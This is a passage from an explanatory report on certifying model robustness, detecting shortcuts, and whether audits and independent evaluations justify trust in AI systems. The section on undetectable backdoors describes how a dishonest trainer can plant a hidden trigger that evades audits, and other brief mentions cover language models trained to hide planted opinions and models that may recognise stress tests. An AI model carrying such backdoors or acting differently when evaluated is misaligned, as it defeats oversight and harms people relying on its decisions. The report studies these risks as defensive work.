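- *New situations.* Something happens that nobody planned for, such as a pandemic that closes whole industries.

Robustness can be defined exactly for small changes and for shifts that someone can list in advance, but not for situations nobody has thought of.

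### A proof for the loan model

Let *f(x)* be the model's decision for an input *x*. The model is robust at *x* within a distance ε if

*f(x′)* = *f(x)* for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for distance, and someone has to choose how to measure it. If each of the three loan inputs may be wrong by up to ε, the score can change by at most ε × (2 + 1 + 2) = 5ε. The refused applicant has a score of −1, so with ε = 0.1 the score can rise to −0.5 at most, and the refusal stands. The decision can change only if ε is above 0.2. An examiner who has the weights can therefore prove, with one multiplication, that the refusal holds for infinitely many similar applications.

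If we measure distance in a straight line instead, the distance from the applicant to the decision boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which is 1/√(2² + 1² + 2²) = 1/3, so no change shorter than 1/3 can get the loan approved.

Random tests are a poor substitute for this calculation. With ε = 0.25, some changes get the loan approved, but only about 0.5% of random changes do, so an examiner who tries 100 has about a 59% chance of finding none that work. A fraudster who knows the weights would make the best change without searching, by raising the income and postcode figures and lowering the debt.

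A robust decision can still be a bad one. A model that refuses everybody is perfectly robust, and this applicant's refusal would stay the same under errors of 0.1 even though it depends on their postcode. Researchers therefore often report *certified accuracy*, the share of test cases in which the model is right and provably stays right within ε.

### Why neural networks are harder

Many networks are built from ReLUs, neurons that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons output zero, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum, and the loan calculation works again. But *n* neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations of zero and positive outputs, each with its own weighted sum. For 300 neurons, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Most of them may never occur, but a checker has to rule them out.

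In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly confirm a given counterexample, but in the worst case no known method can quickly find one or rule them all out. Their program delays splitting a neuron into its two cases for as long as possible, and often never has to split it. They used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. One property was that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

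### Three kinds of guarantee

Reluplex is a *complete verifier*, which means that given enough time, it either proves the property or produces a counterexample. The time needed may be impractically long.

*Bound propagation* is faster but less precise. The checker passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once and works out the range of values each neuron could take. Consider a network that computes the absolute value of *x* as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), and suppose we want to prove that its output never exceeds 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so the checker calculates that their sum is between 0 and 2. The real maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never positive at the same time, but the checker misses this because it tracks each neuron's range separately. It therefore can't prove the 1.5 limit and returns "don't know".

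Bound propagation can still complete the proof if the problem is split at zero. On each half, one neuron always outputs 0, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof succeeds. Combining bounds with splitting is called branch and bound, and the best current verifiers use it with tighter bounds than simple ranges. Barring software bugs, bound propagation never certifies a fragile model as robust, though it may fail to certify a robust one.

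*Randomised smoothing* changes the model so that it is easier to certify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an input many times, run the classifier on every noisy copy and return the most common answer. For a yes-or-no decision, suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the copies, more than half, get the winning answer. The smoothed answer then can't change within a straight-line distance of

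*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If we add noise with σ = 0.5 to the refused applicant's three inputs, the loan model refuses about 75% of the copies. Φ⁻¹ of that share is about 0.67, so *R* is about 0.33, the same distance that we calculated from the weights.

Smoothing needs only queries, so the size of the network hardly matters, and an examiner without the weights could use it. But the examiner has to estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. As *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) sets out, the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original, so a lender who certifies the smoothed model and then uses the ordinary one has no guarantee.

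The guaranteed distances can be very small too. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of length less than 0.5. A change of that size can move a single colour value by up to half its range, but if it is spread equally over all 150,528 values in a photograph, it moves each by only a third of one brightness step. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) adds that the usual noise certifies only regions with the same radius in every direction, and that several papers have proved negative results about the method.

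### What verifiers can handle now

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks with anywhere from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound. A selection of its results:

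| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Slanted handwritten digits | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
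| VGG-16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some of the questions about the aircraft networks originally took days to answer, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 with a limit of about two minutes per question.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 138-million-parameter network had only 18 questions, some of which allowed changes to a single pixel, while more than a third of the questions about transformers roughly 2,000 times smaller remained open. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This result may overstate ACT's ability, because the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to catch. The organisers penalised ACT for ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

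Networks that are easy to certify also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list some of the best classifiers trained to be certifiable on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. One that allows each colour value to change by up to 2 steps out of 255 classifies 84% of the pictures correctly, and for 66% its answer is certified to stay correct under any such change. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures are 57% and 35%.

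An auditor who receives a proof should also ask how it was checked. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and rounding can change an answer that is very close to the boundary. Vibecheck, the tool in second place, was built mostly by an AI coding assistant over two months. It received no penalties, while several tools with years of research behind them did. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that other software can check, which would make the tool's reputation much less important.

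### Language models

The sentence filters in the table are about the closest thing in the competition to a chatbot. One filter recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The researchers drew a box around the numbers for a sentence and its rewordings, and checked whether the filter gives the same answer for every point in the box. For 662 of the 1,080 boxes it doesn't, although some of the failing points may not correspond to any real sentence. A successful proof covers only the small filter, not the language model that produces the numbers, and it applies only to rewordings that fall inside the box.

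Nobody can prove the same for a chatbot by trying every prompt, because the number of prompts grows exponentially with their length, as *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Verifiers that use the weights don't need to try every prompt, but Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, acknowledge that such verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model. Their own work was on single layers of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the attention mechanism in GPT-2's first two layers, but not what the model writes.

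Faster verifiers wouldn't be enough, because someone also has to state what to prove. For images, that statement can use the distance between pixel values. In text, the size of a change isn't a reliable measure of how much the meaning changes, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence and a complete rewrite can leave its meaning unchanged. There is also no formula for "gives harmful advice" that a verifier could apply to any possible reply.

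A verifier may also fail to prove that a model is robust because the model isn't. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token 21% of the time.

### Shifts that someone can describe

Binkyte and colleagues define robustness to shifts in the data as an error that stays within a limit across a whole family of environments. An auditor can sometimes check this with arithmetic. The earlier loan model is wrong about 2% of salaried applicants and 12% of self-employed ones. If a share *q* of applicants are self-employed, the overall error is 2% + 10% × *q*, which stays at or below 5% as long as no more than 30% of applicants are self-employed. The auditor can report this result, provided the report also says that it assumes each group's error rate stays the same.

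Verifiers can cover more complicated shifts if someone builds a model of the shift. The slanted digits in the table come from a second network trained to slant handwriting. The verifier joins this network to the classifier and checks every slant within a certain range. The 64 proofs cover only the images the second network can produce, so they don't apply to smudged ink or a different style of writing.

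### Looking for shortcuts

Interpretability is potentially most useful when nobody can list the changes a model might face. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but has no lasting connection with the outcome. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the image. Anyone who notices this can anticipate problems with a new scanner before any patient gets a wrong diagnosis. The doctors' discovery in the pneumonia model was a similar warning.

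Lee and colleagues give the example of models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that these models could often answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Uncovering and fixing such shortcuts took a lot of trial and error with specially written test sentences. Lee and colleagues hope that good interpretability methods could reveal the shortcuts without anyone having to guess the right test.

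The experiment by Adebayo and colleagues directly tested that hope for image models. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single category: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched the model's answer to the category with the planted signal more than 85% of the time. In the comparison models, this happened less than 10% of the time.

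When the researchers knew about the tag and looked at images containing it, the shaded maps highlighted it, but they often also highlighted it for models that didn't use it. The method based on human concepts gave fewer false alarms, but someone first had to name the tag as a concept. Even people who knew about the blur found it hard to detect.

They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings for models that relied on a planted signal:

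| What participants saw | Not warned about signals | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Shaded maps | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of human concepts | 3 | 2 |

Judging by the medians, explanations may slightly help people who haven't been warned, although the researchers concluded that they don't. Unwarned participants who saw any kind of explanation gave the defective model a median rating one point lower than those who saw none. But that rating was 3, the middle of the scale, which is unlikely to stop a hospital from using the model. Only warned participants who saw the importance of concepts gave a median rating against it.

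These results date from 2022 and cover only images and a few methods, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* reports more positive findings for some explanations. The 2026 experiments with behaviours planted in language models also had mixed results. A sparse autoencoder helped the investigator find one hidden opinion far more often, but white-box tools lowered success on models trained to resist confessing.

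Explanations from newer methods may not be robust either. Lee and colleagues cite a feature, linked to refusing requests, that researchers had identified in chat data but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Ladner and Althoff tested sparse autoencoders and similar tools by swapping words for synonyms. In their opening example, the strongest features for a request about growing a pathogen describe microbial cultures. After a small rewording, the strongest features describe workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. Averaged over the layers, swapping a single word could replace roughly nine of the 20 strongest features in GPT-2's autoencoder.

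Some of that change is legitimate, because the model itself reacts to synonyms. Ladner and Althoff also retrained the autoencoder for one layer so that it provably stayed closer to the model, which cut the largest possible mismatch by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording.

### Stress tests and records

Auditors can collect evidence of robustness without understanding the model. The lender could stress-test its model on applications from the last recession. It could also keep an incident log of every failure after release, and use version control to record which weights it used each day. From these records, an auditor could report that the March model's error rate stayed below 5% on the recession data, and that staff have logged two failures since its release.

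That statement is useful, but it covers only those applications, those weights and the failures that somebody noticed. The next recession may hit different jobs. When the lender retrains the model in June, the auditor has to repeat the test, and any formal proof about the old weights no longer applies. For a language model, the auditor also has to consider whether the model recognised that it was being stress-tested. Of the sources discussed here, only incident logs can contain evidence about situations nobody foresaw, and they record it after the harm has happened.

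### Flaws that nobody can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can hide a flaw that no efficient method will detect. The trainer can do this in any classifier if the auditor can only send queries, and in certain simple kinds of model even if the auditor can inspect all the weights and training data.

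In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train its loan model. The company can then sell customers a trick for getting approved, such as changing the last digits of the amount they ask for. The bank's tests show nothing unusual, because no ordinary application contains the trick. The same technique can produce a model that looks exactly like a robust one, even though every input can be changed slightly to get the opposite answer.

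The proof assumes that no efficient program can solve certain problems from cryptography. An auditor with unlimited computing time could find the flaw. The result about inspecting weights covers only two training methods, both of which rely on randomly chosen features, and one of them produces ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other popular methods. The proof gives no reason to think that honest training produces such flaws by accident.

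Records of training can help where inspection fails. In the versions that inspection doesn't detect, the dishonest company follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The bank could supply those numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the company used them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training alone. This approach also works only if the bank already knows how the model should be trained and is renting only computing power. If the bank is also paying for the company's expertise, Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder and leave it for future work.

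## Does either one justify trust?

A stress test and an incident log can be good evidence about a lender's model, but they don't guarantee that anyone will trust it. One customer may read both and stay suspicious, while another trusts the model because the lender's website looks professional. Trust is an attitude people have, whereas a model's fairness by a given definition, or its robustness to a given change, doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. People may therefore trust a system more or less than it deserves.

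Toreini and colleagues distinguish trust, which is people's response to a technology, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the technology. They add that people may use a service they don't fully trust if they see no alternative. A lender therefore can't treat a large number of applicants as evidence that people trust its model, let alone that the model is trustworthy.

### Trusting a model to do what?

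Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* lists several things people could mean by trusting a model. If they mean only confidence that it is accurate, they need only a good enough test result, and interpretability adds nothing. They may mean feeling at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no other purpose. Or they may mean confidence that the model will serve the real goal, not just the one developers trained it for. For example, someone might trust a crime-forecasting model to predict crime accurately, but not to correct for racial bias in its training data.

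Trust may also mean being comfortable handing over control, and that depends on which cases the model gets right. Suppose a loan officer and a model each judge 90 of 100 applications correctly. If both are wrong about the same ten, the lender loses no accuracy by letting the model decide. If they are wrong about different ones, the officer might catch some of the model's mistakes, so the lender has a reason to keep a person involved.

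*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in a way that allows for these differences. A person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe the model can keep it and accept being vulnerable to what the model does. The contract can be any expectation, such as "this model doesn't discriminate by race", but Jacovi and colleagues insist that people state it. They also hold that trust requires risk. A loan officer who relies on a score risks a default, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal.

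A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract, and trust in the model is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse at keeping the contract, and measuring trust again. If the customer who likes the website would trust a sabotaged model just as much, their trust is unwarranted, even if the real model is excellent. As *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes, trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

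Warranted trust can come from understanding or from evidence of behaviour. The first kind, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic, requires a person to understand the model's true reasoning and find that it matches their idea of good reasoning. A layperson might follow every step of a small decision tree for diagnosing a rare disease without knowing whether the steps make medical sense. A regulator might understand the loan model perfectly and distrust it because of the weight it gives the postcode, which is also a good result because the distrust is warranted.

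Understanding can even give people a reason to rely on a poor model. Suppose a model is right about half of all loan applicants, but an explanation shows that it is right about 90% of salaried applicants and 10% of self-employed ones. A loan officer who knows this can trust the model's decisions on salaried applicants.

The second kind, extrinsic trust, comes from test results, records of real use or an expert's opinion. It is trust in the evaluation. For it to be justified, the test cases must resemble the cases the model will later face, and a model that can't meet the contract must fail the evaluation.

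### Visible weights and large mistakes

Developers often hope explanations will help people rely on a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some worked with a linear model that had two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others with one that had eight. Some saw the model's weights and others only its predictions. On ten ordinary apartments, the two models made the same predictions after rounding, so only the presentation differed. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The averages for the ordinary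 apartments were:

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
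| No model | | | $331,000 |

People who saw the simple model's weights were much better at predicting its output, so it was the most interpretable by the forward-simulation test. But they didn't follow it significantly more closely than others followed the hidden eight-input model. Following it would have helped, because the models were more accurate on average than the people using them.

Participants then saw an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models add $350,000 for every bathroom, so they priced it far too high. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw no weights, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result.

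In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, except among participants who also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights gave people so much detail that they overlooked how unusual the apartment was. Participants in the first two experiments may also have anchored on their own guesses of the model's prediction, but anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing step.

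In the first experiment, participants rated their confidence in the simple visible model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than in the hidden eight-input one, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. A survey alone would therefore have been misleading about how much they relied on the model. The odd apartment is close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues propose, since warranted trust should fall where the model performs worst. For that apartment, people who had seen the weights departed from the model's prediction less than people who hadn't.

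These results come from laypeople using simple linear models for one task. Participants also received a flat payment, so a bad estimate did not reduce their pay. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, the experiments measured reliance, not trust, because nobody was at risk. Other research on explanations has the same problem. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets commonly used to study explanations of language models, and judged that only two or three involved enough effort and risk for the question of trust to be meaningful.

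### Highlighted words

Explanations did much better in an experiment on film reviews. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, paid online workers to label 1,024 reviews as positive or negative. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw the text with three words highlighted that mattered to a model's prediction. These words were chosen by either LIME or COVAR, a simpler method that looks for words that tend to occur with a given prediction.

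| | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78.0% | 8.91 seconds |
| LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 seconds |
| COVAR | 84.5% | 6.66 seconds |

In a second task, sorting books into nine categories, the gains were smaller. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.9% with COVAR.

Schmidt and Biessmann also calculated a "trust coefficient", which compares how closely people's answers match the model's predictions with how closely they match the truth:

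*T* = (information shared with the model's predictions) / (information shared with the right answers)

A value of *T* above 1 means that people's answers followed the model more closely than the truth. For film reviews, *T* was 0.713 with plain text, 0.961 with LIME and 1.215 with COVAR. The method that helped workers most also led them to repeat the model's mistakes. *T* measures how much the model influenced the workers, and calling that trust is odd because they didn't know that a model existed.

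The two studies seem to disagree partly because they made different comparisons. In the apartment experiments, everyone except the group without a model saw the same predictions, so the weights could help only by showing people when to believe the predictions. In the film experiment, the highlights were the only information workers had from the model. Someone who sees "hilarious" highlighted can guess what the model predicted, so the gain may resemble the gain from having any model at all, which cut the average error on apartment prices from $331,000 to less than $250,000. Schmidt and Biessmann didn't test a group that saw only the model's predictions, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped beyond hinting at the prediction.

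The form of the explanation may matter too. Three highlighted words direct attention to the text a worker has to judge, whereas a table of weights can distract from the apartment. But both studies found that explanations can make people more likely to follow a model's errors, so an explanation that improves decisions on average may still make people worse at noticing when the model is wrong.

### Trusting the auditor instead

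Most customers will never study a model's weights and can't verify the explanations in their letters, but they could rely on someone who has checked the model. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust "by proxy" and point out that whether the expert deserves trust is a question about trust between people. Toreini and colleagues draw on a well-known account of such trust, in which people judge one another by ability, benevolence and integrity.

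The customer therefore needs reasons to believe the auditor. An incompetent auditor will miss problems, and one who depends on the lender for income may keep quiet about them. An auditor without enough access has to take the lender's word. If nobody publishes the standard, the customer can't know what test the lender passed.

When these conditions aren't met, an audit can do harm. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* describes how audits can substitute for explanations of opaque systems, but warns of "audit-washing", in which an inadequate audit gives false assurance that a company is complying with laws or norms. For example, the Federal Trade Commission often requires American companies that settle privacy cases to get an outside assessment. These assessments compare a company with its own goals, not an external standard. One assessment suggested that Google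 had complied perfectly during a period when several court rulings went against it, some of which suggested it had broken wiretapping laws.

How much we can learn from a passed audit depends on how often bad systems pass. Suppose 70% of lenders' models meet a standard, and an audit passes 95% of those. If it also passes 90% of the bad ones, then 71% of the models that pass are good, so customers learn almost nothing from a pass. If it passes only 20% of the bad ones, 92% of the models that pass are good. The test for warranted trust uses the same idea, because an audit can warrant trust only if a worse model would probably have got a worse report.

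One way to answer the charge of audit-washing is for auditors to say how much they checked. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would let readers distinguish an audit based on a few weeks of queries from one based on years of full access. Someone would still have to oversee the auditors to make sure they apply the levels honestly. New York's experience with its hiring law suggests that this oversight can also fail, since the city's agency missed nearly all of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found.

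Even a tough, independent audit may change little. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors published a report that sharply criticised the company. Facebook had no obligation to follow the recommendations, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said that it would not make every change they called for. Better assurance levels wouldn't have helped, because they don't oblige a company to act on an audit's findings.

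### Whether companies act on findings

AI companies may have the same problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* covers 449 evaluation reports, published between March 2023 and August 2026, on leading AI models. The researchers found 211 adverse findings that could indicate a safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 of these met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of the 179 (86%). Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

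A company counted as responding only if it took a specific measure, such as a new safeguard, and publicly attributed it to the finding. The 86% may therefore include problems that companies fixed quietly. But customers can't base trust on repairs that nobody has disclosed, so the figure is still bad news for anyone who hopes to rely on these evaluations. The researchers recommend formal rules for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport.

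### Who chooses the evaluators

Companies also decide who evaluates them. According to Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models itself, several companies have voluntarily given some evaluators access to models before release. Uninvited researchers may face obstacles. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer comprehensively protected outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that a lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare.

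Some evaluators now have much more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* reported that a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, was starting to get similar access and would publish its risk assessments. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

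This goes well beyond black-box testing, and without a veto, Anthropic will find it harder to hide bad results. The funding is a weaker point. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though it has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The fee doesn't necessarily make a firm as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in people trusting the technology.

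*Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until there are, two evaluators with equally good access could reach conclusions that outsiders can't compare, a difficulty summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

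### Can checking replace understanding?

Shen (2022) makes the strongest claim for checking, arguing in *Trust in AI* that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, whereas the ability to run a model at will is both. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually learn to rely on the device.

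Shen argues from a definition that running the model is sufficient. A contract specifies the relevant inputs, some tasks and a pass mark, and a program must be able to compute each task from the model's behaviour. Anyone who can run the model on any input can therefore collect evidence about whether it meets the contract. To show that understanding isn't sufficient, Shen compares models with software. Programmers can trust a very short program after reading it, but they test a long one, however carefully they have read it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users that he had only proved some code correct and had not tried it.

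The definition leaves out contracts about the model's reasons, such as a ban on treating a postcode as a sign of ethnicity. Queries alone can't settle whether a model meets such a contract. Shen accepts that the testing may take enormous effort, and that interpretability can require less data and work better with incompletely specified contracts. Shen would rather people specify their contracts better, but they can't write terms for a problem they haven't thought of.

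Few people can run a lender's model at will. An applicant has to trust the lender as well as the model, and Shen treats trust in the lender as a separate problem. One country may be sure that another's nuclear weapons work as advertised and still not trust how that country will use them. Similarly, an applicant could be certain that the loan score is accurate and still worry that the lender will raise the threshold or sell the applicant's data.

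If an independent auditor has checked claims about a model's outputs, a customer can trust those claims without understanding the model. Understanding even a simple model is a poor substitute for such a check, because an applicant who fully understands a published formula still needs someone to confirm that the lender uses it. To check claims about why a model produced an output, the auditor has to understand its mechanism, even if the customer never does.
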